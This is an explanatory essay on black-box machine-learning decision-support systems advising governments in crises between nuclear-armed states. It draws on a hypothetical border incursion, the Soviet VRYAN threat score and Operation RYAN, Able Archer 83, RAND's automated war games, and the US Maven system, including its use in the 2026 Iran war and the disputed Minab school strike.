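# Opaque predictive algorithms as advisers to governments in crises between nuclear-armed rivals

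## What these systems do and why nuclear rivalry raises the stakes

A decision-support system is software that helps a person make decisions by organising information, predicting events or recommending actions. Armed forces increasingly build these systems with machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Many of these systems are black boxes, meaning that users can see the inputs and outputs but cannot get an explanation of how one led to the other in a form they can check. When a government uses such a system in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival, a wrong output could contribute to a war that neither side wanted.

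Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) finds that states are relying more on these weapons as instruments of national power while the danger of miscalculation grows.

### An incursion at night

In a hypothetical crisis, two neighbouring nuclear-armed countries, State A and State B, claim the same stretch of border. One night about 150 soldiers cross from B's side and attack an outpost that A's troops hold. A's decision-support system draws on satellite images, drone video, intercepted radio traffic and reports from the outpost. Within minutes it labels the incursion the opening of a planned offensive and recommends conventional missile strikes on the bases where B would gather troops and supplies for a larger attack. When A's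 leader asks why the system reached that conclusion, nobody in the room knows.

The label could be correct, or it could be a false alarm, meaning a warning of an attack that is not under way or not planned. A local commander may have acted without orders, or B's government may have wanted only a brief skirmish.

In a June 2025 paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, SIPRI set out three functions of military decision support, and A's system performs all of them. The descriptive function organises data into a picture of the situation, in this case a map showing the attackers' position, their estimated number and a column of trucks moving towards the border inside B. The predictive function looks for patterns that point to future events. It produces a threat estimate, which is the probability that a rival is preparing or has begun a particular attack, and on this night the estimate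 is high. The prescriptive function generates possible courses of action, which here include the strikes on the staging bases.

The SIPRI paper points out that the way a system presents information can lead people to escalatory conclusions even when the system recommends nothing. If the map shows the trucks in the same red as the attackers, an official may half believe in an offensive before the system gives any probability.

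The SIPRI paper distinguishes puzzles, which involve making sense of data, from mysteries, such as a rival's intentions or resolve. What the trucks are carrying is a puzzle that a better photograph might solve. The intentions of B's leaders are a mystery, even to a human analyst, because the leaders may not have decided yet. The recommended strikes make sense only if the system has predicted those intentions correctly.

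### How a conflict grows

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict past a limit that at least one side regards as important. *Understanding Escalation*, a RAND study for the US Army (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025), emphasises that the two sides need not agree on where the limits lie, so one government can cross a limit that it does not know exists.

Analysts usually distinguish three kinds of escalation. Deliberate escalation is what a state intends. Inadvertent escalation happens when a state acts on purpose but does not expect the act to cross its rival's limit. Accidental escalation comes from a mistake or from an action that nobody in authority approved.

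The Korean War widened in late 1950 through a famous miscalculation. General Douglas MacArthur drove his forces towards the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, and China entered the war, which the American side had not intended. On 9 March 2022, India fired a cruise missile into Pakistan by accident. According to CISS, a Pakistani research centre, it flew 124 kilometres through Pakistani territory in 3 minutes and 44 seconds before it crashed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* explains that the missile apparently had no self-destruct mechanism, so nobody could stop it after launch. It killed no one, and Pakistan responded with a strong condemnation, but the same accident during a border war might have ended differently.

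Strikes by State A could be both deliberate and inadvertent escalation. They would be deliberate because A's leader would order them knowing that they widen the fighting. But if the label is a false alarm, A believes it is defending itself against an offensive, while B sees missiles landing on its territory in answer to a skirmish. The escalation would be inadvertent in that A may expect a limited reply and get a much larger one. Threats from B would do little to prevent this, because deterrence works by making a rival fear the consequences of a choice, and A does not realise which choice it is making.

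A also cannot count on B to recognize a mistake as a mistake. Mazarr and colleagues write that in a war or an intense crisis, a state whose limit has been crossed will more likely than not assume that the rival crossed it deliberately.

### When a conventional strike threatens nuclear forces

Suppose that one of B's staging bases also houses mobile launchers for missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. A radar beside the base warns of both aircraft and nuclear missiles. When A attacks the base to hit troops and fuel, B's leaders see explosions at a site that belongs to their nuclear forces, and then the radar stops working.

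*Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities* (Acton, 2018) uses "entanglement" to describe how nuclear command and warning systems also serve conventional operations or are vulnerable to conventional attack. The United States, for example, uses the same satellites to detect a nuclear attack and to direct its defences against conventional ballistic missiles. China's air-defence radars help protect both nuclear and conventional forces, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire both kinds of warhead.

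Acton describes several ways in which a strike on such systems could lead to nuclear use. In one, which Acton calls crisis instability, the victim believes the strike is part of an effort to destroy its nuclear deterrent and fears further attacks. It might use nuclear weapons, though Acton thinks it would more likely threaten to. It might also scatter its mobile missiles to protect them, which the other side could mistake for preparation to fire. In an interactive scenario made for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Indian leaders see Pakistan moving missiles into the field and have almost no time to judge whether the purpose is protection or retaliation. In the border example, A's system would receive the movement of B's launchers as new data, and if it had already classified the night's events as an offensive, it could easily treat the movement as confirmation.

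Acton's other main route, "misinterpreted warning", begins with an attack on a rival's sensors. If American defences were shooting down Russia's conventional missiles over Europe, Russia might attack the US early-warning system to weaken those defences. Washington could conclude that Russia was clearing the way for a limited nuclear strike.

Kroenig and Massa, in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, dispute that entanglement is so dangerous. They reject the idea that a state would fire its nuclear weapons for fear of losing them. They point out that states have often used dual-capable systems without setting off a nuclear war, and argue that such systems may strengthen deterrence.

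The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 gives their argument some support. In the 2019 crisis, no military bases came under attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*. In 2025, India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear-related roles, according to Scroll's report on SIPRI's 2026 assessment. The war ended after four days without nuclear use. Yet Matt Korda said in SIPRI's 2025 announcement that those strikes, combined with disinformation from third parties, had risked turning a conventional conflict into a nuclear crisis. In the 2026 assessment, quoted by The Tribune, SIPRI credits both governments with taking "deliberate steps" to keep the fighting conventional.

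So strikes on shared bases do not automatically lead to nuclear use. But the outcome in 2025 depended on both governments trying to limit the conflict. A government has less reason to try if it believes its rival has just begun a planned offensive, and A's system produces that belief.

### Less time for doubt

During the same conflict, an Indian BrahMos cruise missile flew towards Pakistan's Nur Khan airbase. According to NDTV, Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said the military had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the missile might carry a nuclear warhead. Missile flight times between neighbours are short whatever their policies, and some policies leave even less time to decide.

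Launch on warning is a posture in which a state can fire its nuclear forces on warning of an incoming attack, before the attack lands, to avoid losing the weapons on the ground. Leaders may therefore have to act on data from sensors and software before any explosion confirms the attack. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, notes that they may have to make this decision in minutes, while other nuclear decisions could allow days or weeks. Russia and the United States maintain this posture and own most of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads that, by SIPRI's count for January 2026, are on ballistic missiles at high alert.

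States that store warheads away from their missiles take longer to launch, which leaves more time to discover a false alarm. China and India have traditionally stored theirs this way, but that safeguard may be weakening. SIPRI now thinks both countries may occasionally mount a small number of warheads on missiles in peacetime, and The Wire gives SIPRI's figure for India as 12.

The number of people who must approve a nuclear strike also matters. In the United States, Russia and France, the national leader alone can order one. China may require the approval of a collective body. Where one person decides, a misleading briefing has to convince only that person, because no colleague can veto the order.

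In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had time to doubt the report. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew that the system was new and had seen little testing. He did not report an attack, and there was none; the system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) retells the episode as a warning about false alarms from neural networks. Petrov could use what he knew about how wars start and about the machine's weaknesses. An official who faces a black box may know plenty about how wars start but very little about the weaknesses of the system.

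Faster software could in principle help. Messmer argues that artificial intelligence in early-warning systems might give leaders more time to decide, because it can analyse data faster and more thoroughly than people can. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, likewise sees room for improvement in how the semi-automated American warning systems process, verify and present information. But Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current systems can speed up escalation and flood leaders with information. Both effects are plausible. If the system saves A's leader ten minutes, the benefit depends on whether there is anything to check and whether the leader uses the time to check the label or to act on it.

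### Why nobody in the room knows

An older warning program might contain a rule that raises the alarm if more than 200 military vehicles are within 30 kilometres of the border and fuel convoys have moved forward in the past three days. The rule may be poor, but an officer can read it, see what set off the alarm and telephone someone to ask about the convoys.

A trained model is built differently, from past cases that engineers collect. Each case has observations and a label that records whether an attack followed. The model starts with arbitrary numerical settings, called weights, and calculates an output for each case. A training program measures how far the output is from the label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the outputs fit the past cases well. On the night of the incursion, the model puts new observations through the same calculation,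 which may involve millions of weights or more. No single weight stands for "fuel convoys". The pattern that raised the estimate might be sensible, or it might be an accident of the examples, such as the season in which most past attacks happened. Messmer adds that there is little data from nuclear crises, so a model trained on other kinds of crisis may misread the signals in this one.

This kind of complexity is one source of opacity. An engineer could print out every weight, but doing so would not answer the leader's question.

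Secrecy also makes these systems opaque, and disclosure would remove the secrecy without making the systems any less complex. A contractor may refuse to reveal how it trained the model, or an intelligence agency may withhold the source of an intercepted message. Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, describes the effects of using opaque software in classified decision-making. Legislators, courts and other outsiders find it harder to check the government, and even the officials who make the decisions cannot fully understand how they were reached.

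Finally, the people using a system may lack the time or expertise to inspect it, even if it is neither secret nor especially complicated. SIPRI's June 2025 paper points out that even users who fully understand a system's logic may be unable to assess an output properly, because the decision is urgent or the data are too complex. Even the readable rule about vehicles and convoys is opaque in practice to a leader who has four minutes and has never seen it. Peacetime training and rehearsal can help with this problem, but they cannot make a complex model's reasons readable or remove the pressure to accept its output unchecked, known as automation bias.

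### Advice and launch

None of this requires a machine that fires nuclear weapons. The best-known system that came close to that role is the Soviet Union's Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which Pranay Vaddi, a former US arms-control official, mentions in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. It was meant to send a retaliatory order even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. A decision-support system has no such power, because a person reads its output and can ignore it. The News International reports that, as far as SIPRI can tell, artificial intelligence in nuclear command currently does supporting work such as maintenance and monitoring, and has no part in launch or targeting decisions.

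Several governments, including China and the United States in November 2024, have promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. State A could make the same promise and keep it throughout the night of the incursion, yet still hit B's bases with conventional missiles because of an algorithm's label that nobody could explain. A's leader would then make any decision about nuclear weapons during a war that the label had helped to start.

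Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, welcomes the agreement on launch decisions but thinks it distracts from this harder problem. Software can shape a nuclear decision indirectly, through intelligence analysis, conventional targeting or the summary of a report. The leader who receives the resulting brief may not know that a model contributed to it.

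## The Soviet computer model that scored the danger of nuclear attack

In 1979 the Soviet Union began using a computer model to judge how likely the United States was to launch a nuclear attack. The KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, had developed the model in the mid-1970s. It was called VRYAN, from the Russian words for "surprise nuclear missile attack". Its results went to the Politburo, the small committee that ran the country.

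Most public knowledge of the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel that advises the US president. Board members read hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. They never saw VRYAN's data and relied instead on secret reporting about the model, the most important of which reached American intelligence only in 1987. The government released the report in 2015 with many passages blacked out, including most of the clues to who supplied the information.

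### How the score worked

In the late 1970s, the KGB reportedly told the Politburo that it could no longer assess the balance between the superpowers without a computer. Western technology was advancing quickly and relations with the United States had become more complicated. The Politburo approved the project.

Military and economic specialists built a database of about 40,000 elements and gave each one a weight. According to the board, they reportedly chose the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, with help from economists and officers elsewhere in the government. The State Planning Committee sent classified figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves.

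The program reduced all this to one score. It fixed the combined economic, military and political power of the United States at 100 and expressed Soviet power on the same scale. The specialists believed that the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at a score of 60, but they wanted 70 for a margin of safety. They regarded 40 as the critical line. The KGB could calculate the score at any time and reportedly sent the Politburo a monthly report.

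At first some KGB officers hoped that technical progress would raise the Soviet score, but by 1984 it had fallen to 45, well below the safe level and five points above the critical line.

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military leadership would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. Part of a sentence in the report says that the Soviet Union would launch a preemptive attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40, but censors removed the beginning, so a reader cannot tell whether it describes a plan, an informant's opinion or a rumour. The board writes that the model was apparently not tied to any military plans and that its influence on the Politburo's thinking is unclear. It found no evidence that the Politburo had prepared contingency plans based on the score. The sentence about preemption is therefore weak evidence that a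 low score would have led to war.

### From strength to intention

VRYAN's score measured Soviet power relative to American power, which the program always set at 100. If the score stood at 60 and American power then grew by half while Soviet power stayed the same, the score would fall to 40. The reading would go from safe to critical even if nobody in Washington had considered an attack. A secret American decision to strike next month would also hardly change the score, because it would hardly change the two countries' budgets, labour forces or natural resources.

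A low score was a warning only if one assumed that a United States with decisive superiority might be inclined to attack. The KGB's analysts worked on that assumption, according to a 1988 US intelligence estimate quoted by the board. In terms of SIPRI's distinction between puzzles and mysteries, the computer worked on an enormous puzzle, the balance of power, while the KGB relied on the assumption to answer the mystery of what American leaders wanted.

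The premise had some basis, because Soviet forces were vulnerable to a surprise attack around 1980. None of the long-range bombers were ready for immediate take-off, and only 15 to 18 per cent of the missile submarines were on patrol or heading to their patrol areas. Simulations that American intelligence later ran to approximate VRYAN suggested that, after an American first strike, the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads that its war aims required. Soviet military doctrine also held that the side that struck first with massed nuclear weapons would gain an overwhelming advantage, and it was natural to suppose that the Americans had noticed this too.

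Some of the fear was based on bad data. The American Pershing II missile, which arrived in West Germany in late 1983, had a range of 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from its planned bases. Warsaw Pact sources put its range at 2,500 kilometres, enough to hit Moscow with about eight minutes' warning.

Even with perfect data, though, having the opportunity to attack is different from wanting to. The United States had an even greater advantage from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it did not attack the Soviet Union. Yuri Andropov, who ran the KGB and later the country, also expressed doubts in private. In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Schaefer, Jones and Fischer quote the East German record of a July 1981 conversation in which Andropov said that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". He thought the Americans wanted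 enough superiority to checkmate the Soviet Union without fighting, but added that he might be wrong.

A leader who shared that view could have accepted every number in VRYAN and still rejected the warning. The board suspects, however, that the model's scientific appearance particularly appealed to the Soviet leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers. According to the 1988 estimate, the model's results may have added to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters.

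### Reports that Moscow had asked for

Two months before that conversation, Andropov had taken a much harder line at a large KGB conference, declaring that the new American administration was actively preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. The KGB made warning of such an attack its top priority for collecting intelligence. Historians usually call this effort Operation RYAN, while the board uses "VRYAN" for both the computer model and the collection. Andropov gave a special institute only until November 1981 to send out its first instructions, and some field officers reportedly thought the instructions were poor because they were rushed.

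Some of the requests made obvious sense, such as watching the aircraft that would serve as the president's headquarters in a nuclear war. More strangely, Moscow also wanted to know about the flow of money and gold on Wall Street and the movement of fine jewellery and rare paintings, presumably because rich people who knew a war was coming would try to save their valuables.

By November 1984 the KGB had a catalogue of 292 indicators of a coming attack. They concerned politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy, and many involved buildings in Washington, down to the White House parking lot. East Germany's foreign intelligence service reported in 1986 that it could cover 226 of them, though some better than others.

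Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer who co-wrote *Forecasting Nuclear War*, finds no sign that the KGB ranked these indicators or gave them numerical weights, and in that respect the catalogue was cruder than the computer model. The surviving documents do not show how many indicators had to appear together before anyone declared that an attack was coming.

Fischer also thinks that some of the indicators reflected how the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, would itself have prepared for war, for instance by stockpiling oil and mass-slaughtering cattle. Even good intelligence did not always correct such assumptions. The KGB and the East Germans had well-placed agents at NATO headquarters and knew that NATO had designed its crisis procedures to warn of a Warsaw Pact attack, but they decided that NATO could use the same procedures to launch its own.

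In February 1983 KGB headquarters told its stations in NATO countries to report on the danger of nuclear attack every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. According to the board, none of the political officers who worked on these reports in London believed that an attack was near. Two of them complained to the head of the station that Moscow was mistaken. They also suspected that the station had contributed to the mistake by sending alarmist reports to satisfy Moscow's demands.

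The reports continued anyway. In March 1984 the head of the London station ordered a report on a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an airbase in southern England. The information came from a British newspaper, but it reached Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". The same month a junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to a BBC report on cruise missiles. The station also reported a local campaign for blood donors, because it had instructions to look for blood drives. Headquarters singled out that report as especially interesting.

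These items looked more serious in Moscow than in London. KGB reports from the field usually did not name a specific source, so an analyst at headquarters could easily mistake a newspaper story for the work of a spy. The officers also selected facts that matched their instructions and left out the context. They might report a blood drive, for example, without mentioning that it took place every spring and so was no sign of war. Each report seemed to confirm what headquarters already feared, and headquarters responded by asking for more. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British, called this a "vicious circle".

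Some senior officials recognised the danger of false indicators. Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, discussed it with East German officials in Berlin in August 1984. Markus Wolf, the head of East Germany's foreign intelligence service, recorded the talks in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (1984).

Shapkin warned that the sheer number of Western military measures, and of indicators pointing to them, could deceive the people watching. But a real surprise attack might also set off only a few of the indicators on the list, because about a third of the West's nuclear forces were always at high readiness. Shapkin's solution was to keep only the indicators without which a surprise attack would be impossible, and to concentrate on learning of the political decision to attack. This was sensible but difficult, because it required an agent close to the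 people who would make that decision, or a document from their circle. Fischer concludes that neither service had such an agent.

An attachment to Wolf's note describes a new KGB division for the RYAN work, with 50 of the 300 posts set aside for the whole effort. One of the division's sections would continually assess whether events "actually constitute a crisis or not". The KGB's secrecy rules would have made that assessment harder. Officers abroad would not see the list of indicators, only tasks based on it. Analysts who monitored the indicators would receive raw intelligence after colleagues had removed anything that might identify the source. Such rules protect spies, but they also prevent an analyst from discovering that two alarming reports come from the same newspaper.

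Wolf's service did what Moscow asked and compiled its own catalogue. In his 1997 memoir, which Schaefer and colleagues quote, Wolf called the exercise "a burdensome waste of time".

### November 1983

The most disputed episode of the war scare took place from 7 to 11 November 1983, six weeks after the false alarm that Stanislav Petrov dismissed. NATO was holding Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised releasing nuclear weapons. That year they tested new procedures and simulated moving from normal readiness through several stages to a general alert.

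The board describes an unusually strong Soviet reaction. Moscow asked KGB stations in Western Europe to report on the alert status of American bases and look for signs of an impending attack. Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions. The air force suspended its other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to have more planes available for combat. Air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them.

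Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, learned that Soviet air units had raised their alert status. He recommended that American forces not raise theirs, and they did not. The board calls this decision fortunate but ill-informed, because nobody had told the officers running the exercise how worried the Soviet leaders might be.

How close this came to war is disputed. The board believes that Soviet military leaders may have seriously feared a real attack under cover of the exercise, but it admits that how deep this fear went is hard to judge and that American intelligence detected no large-scale preparations for war. In May 1984, US intelligence agencies had concluded much more confidently that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict and that talk of war was propaganda.

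The historian Simon Miles also rejects the idea of a near-war. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, he points out that the link between Operation RYAN and Able Archer depends on Gordievsky's testimony. Gordievsky described urgent telegrams that reached London on 8 or 9 November, but their text has not become public. Files from former Warsaw Pact countries show that RYAN was little more than a research and development project at that time. Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran KGB foreign intelligence, later named the Soviet shooting down of a Korean airliner in September 1983 as the most dangerous event of the decade. Able Archer does not appear in the many Russian memoirs and histories that Miles consulted.

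Nate Jones, another co-writer of *Forecasting Nuclear War*, takes the danger more seriously. He notes that the exercise would have matched several entries in the KGB's catalogue, including large airlifts of American troops, preparation of protective equipment and changes in how commanders sent nuclear orders. However, the surviving catalogue dates from a year after the exercise, and a match does not prove that anyone in Moscow concluded an attack was coming.

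The Soviet air force alert is firmer evidence, because American intelligence detected it independently of Gordievsky. It suggests that some commanders took precautions, but it does not show that the Politburo was close to ordering a first strike. No public evidence links any decision that November to a VRYAN score.

Miles's description of RYAN as an unfinished project seems to conflict with the board's statement that the computer model was running from 1979, but the two may be describing different things. The model calculated national power from economic and military statistics, while the project that Miles found in the archives collected and processed reports about preparations for an attack. In 1984 the KGB was still revising its plans for the technology for that project, and Shapkin told Wolf's staff that, in Soviet experience, a computer project might never work if its software problems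 remained unsolved. The archival evidence is still a reason to be cautious about the board's more impressive description of the model.

The board criticized American analysts at least as much as it worried about Soviet ones. In their estimate of May 1984, the American analysts drew one strong conclusion and explained away the facts that did not fit. Robert McFarlane, then the president's national security adviser, found it hard to believe that the Soviets could fear an American attack, because he knew how preposterous the idea was. The board recommended that analysts set out each major interpretation of the evidence and judge separately how probable it is and how dangerous it would be to reject it if it were true. With this approach, an analyst in 1984 could have thought genuine Soviet fear unlikely and still advised against provocative exercises. Neither VRYAN's single score nor the American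 estimate gave leaders this kind of advice.

The scare faded in late 1984 and early 1985. The board presumes that Soviet leaders reconsidered partly because the attack they had expected for more than two years never came, and the huge collection effort had found no solid evidence of one. Several of the officials most suspicious of the United States had also died or lost their posts. In January 1985 the acting head of the London station tried to discuss RYAN with a friend at headquarters, who answered with what the board calls "a strong Russian expletive". Stations still had to keep reporting, however, and Schaefer and colleagues publish monthly KGB summaries that run until April 1989.

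### Programmed players at RAND

American researchers also used computers to represent a nuclear rival, but to explore hypothetical wars rather than to estimate whether a real one was about to begin. At the RAND Strategy Assessment Center, with support from the Pentagon's director of net assessment, they automated war games. Davis and Winnefeld (1983), in *The RAND Strategy Assessment Center*, explain that decision models with rules of thumb replaced human teams so that analysts could run many scenarios. A "Red Agent" played the Soviet side and a "Blue Agent" the American side, each choosing its strategy from sets of written rules called "analytic war plans". The researchers also planned to represent deception, confusion and divided leadership. Bennett and Davis (1984), in *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis*, report that the prototype raised very challenging questions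 about how to use people and machines together. Red Agent's rules were an American theory of Soviet behaviour, and if the theory was wrong, every game would repeat the error. However, an expert on the Soviet Union could read the rules and object to them.

### Weights that people chose

As with the RAND games, people had decided what went into VRYAN. A KGB economist could in principle look up the weight for currency reserves, ask a colleague to justify it, change it and see what happened to the score. Individual weights in a learned model like State A's have no such meaning, so nobody could justify one in the same way. This difference mattered less to a Politburo member who got a reading of 45 and could not have gone through 40,000 elements before the meeting.

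VRYAN's builders also had no past cases to test their weights against, because no country had ever launched a surprise nuclear missile attack. They drew on the Second World War instead. A modern developer faces the shortage of nuclear cases that Messmer describes, but can measure how well a model fits its training examples, which the KGB could not do.

Both kinds of system depend on the people who supply the data. If the KGB had trained a model on the cables from London, the training data would have included the blood drive and the newspaper story as signs of war. Nothing in the data would have shown that the officers who reported them did not believe an attack was coming.

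The KGB's most doubtful assumption was that American superiority would lead to an American attack, but anyone could state that assumption and dispute it. In a model that turns satellite images and radio traffic directly into a probability of attack, the assumption linking what a rival can do to what it intends is somewhere in the weights. A's leader may disagree with the model's answer but cannot find that assumption to examine it.

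## The systems governments use today

Governments have software that sorts intelligence, finds targets and drafts plans for military staffs, whose conclusions may then reach a leader in a briefing. No current system in the public record sends a threat estimate to the leader of a nuclear-armed state as directly as VRYAN, whose score reportedly went to the Politburo every month.

The public record is uneven. The United States publishes far more about its military software than most other nuclear-armed states, and Pranay Vaddi told ChinaTalk that how countries bring AI into their armed forces is a well-kept secret. News stories also often don't distinguish software that forces already use from experiments, contracts for products that may not exist yet, and tools that generals hope to have.

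### Maven

The best-documented system in service is Maven, which US forces use to find targets and plan strikes. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, it grew out of a project that the Pentagon founded in 2017 because American drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Google worked on the project at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place. The current software, the Maven Smart System, puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map.

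An analyst might use it to target a missile launcher. A computer-vision model, trained to recognise objects in images, draws a yellow box around a possible launcher in live drone video, and the analyst checks the label and accepts it. Another algorithm then proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could hit the launcher. The analyst can compare how soon each could strike, how far away it is and how much fuel it needs. A user can order the strike from the same screen and watch the result.

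The map performs the function SIPRI calls descriptive, and the ranking performs the one it calls prescriptive. The predictive function seems to come mainly from language models, which are machine-learning systems trained to continue text. Users can ask them for assessments and recommendations in ordinary words. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. That would extend Maven's work from puzzles to mysteries. But Batir was describing what the models can do, and there is no public example of Maven assessing a nuclear rival's intentions during a crisis.

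According to CSIS, Anthropic's Claude has powered Maven's language-model features, reportedly including during the war in Iran. Its future in Maven came into doubt in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (Rozouvan and Barton) reports that a Marine Corps colonel confirmed in March that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply technology for classified networks, but CSIS could not establish which of their models, if any, would go into Maven.

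Stanislav Petrov doubted the Soviet warning system partly because he knew its weaknesses. An analyst who uses a language model can also learn where it tends to go wrong, but must start again when a different model replaces it, even if the interface looks the same.

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates that it now has about 80,000. Its users include the Joint Staff, which works for the president's chief military adviser. Every US combatant command uses Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). That should include Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, although there is no public description of how it uses Maven. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a permanent programme with its own place in the budget.

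### The war in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven existed. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds or less. The average does not measure how long anyone spent on each target, because teams work on many at once and may have prepared some long before the war.

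In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell of more than 2,000. CSIS argues that the system can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour. That may be true when the data are good, but a cell of 20 has fewer people who might notice that something is wrong.

The software reportedly did more in Iran than find objects in images. According to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, the Pentagon was reportedly using AI to recommend hundreds of targets, locate them, rank them by importance and evaluate whether striking them was legal.

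On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Accounts of the cause differ:

- Investigators' preliminary findings in early March, which Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* summarises, were that a Tomahawk missile hit the school because the targeting information was outdated.
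- Senior commanders reportedly bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date. This comes from Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), an Iranian state outlet's account of reporting by CNN.
- Pentagon investigators found that flawed intelligence, old imagery and over-reliance on AI all contributed, according to a Bloomberg investigation that The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* describes. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, adds staffing cuts to Bloomberg's list, so the headline's emphasis on AI is too simple.
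- Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September 2026 in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web.

Most of these accounts could be true together. The software may have quickly passed on an old record, and the people who should have checked it may not have done so. The disagreement is about how much the AI contributed. A staff working by hand could also have hit the school if it had relied on the same record. If commanders did bypass the warnings in the database, at least one piece of software had correctly flagged a problem.

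In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the Minab school strike and had committed a war crime by failing to take feasible precautions to verify that the target was military. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported the finding in *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026).

Judging how much the AI mattered would require knowing which system proposed the target, what its data showed, who reviewed the target and for how long. The Pentagon began an investigation in March that may have established these facts. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for several months, but that advisers to the defence secretary planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections. On 26 November, Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

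The war is therefore good evidence that a nuclear-armed state uses these systems in combat and at great speed, but much weaker evidence about escalation between nuclear rivals. Maven helped select targets in a war that leaders had already decided to fight, against a country without nuclear weapons. There is no public evidence that it was used to advise the president on whether to start or widen the war.

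The same kind of error could still matter in a nuclear crisis. State A's database entry for the base that houses State B's mobile nuclear launchers might be three years old and list only troops and fuel. Even if the system had judged B's intentions correctly, A's leader could then approve what looks like a limited conventional strike and hit part of B's nuclear force.

### Plans and forecasts

Maven's ranking algorithm only identifies which weapon could hit a given target, while other American projects try to draft whole plans. In DASH-2, an Air Force experiment in July 2025, participants had to work out how to strike a set of targets with a set of aircraft and weapons. Freedberg's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* reports that AI algorithms wrote plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but some of these plans would not have worked. An experienced planner can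 often catch such mistakes, for instance by noticing that an aircraft lacks the fuel to reach its target, but has no similarly quick way to check a prediction of how a rival government will react.

The US Army has a similar experiment called COA-GPT, named after "course of action", the military term for an option. According to the Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, it lets planners generate and compare options, and researchers took it to the Army's largest experimental exercise, at Fort Irwin in California. Its programme manager, Amar Marathe, describes it as a tool for soldiers, not a replacement for them.

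Thunderforge is closer to the decisions that could lead to nuclear escalation. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced the project in March 2025 and chose Scale AI to lead it. The software would help the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe plan campaigns and test them in war games. These commands would direct much of the fighting in a war with China or Russia. The announcement describes the Pentagon's plans for the software but doesn't include evidence of how well it works.

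The Pentagon also announced broader contracts for advanced AI in July 2025, awarding $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to *AI Goes to War* (Klare, 2026).

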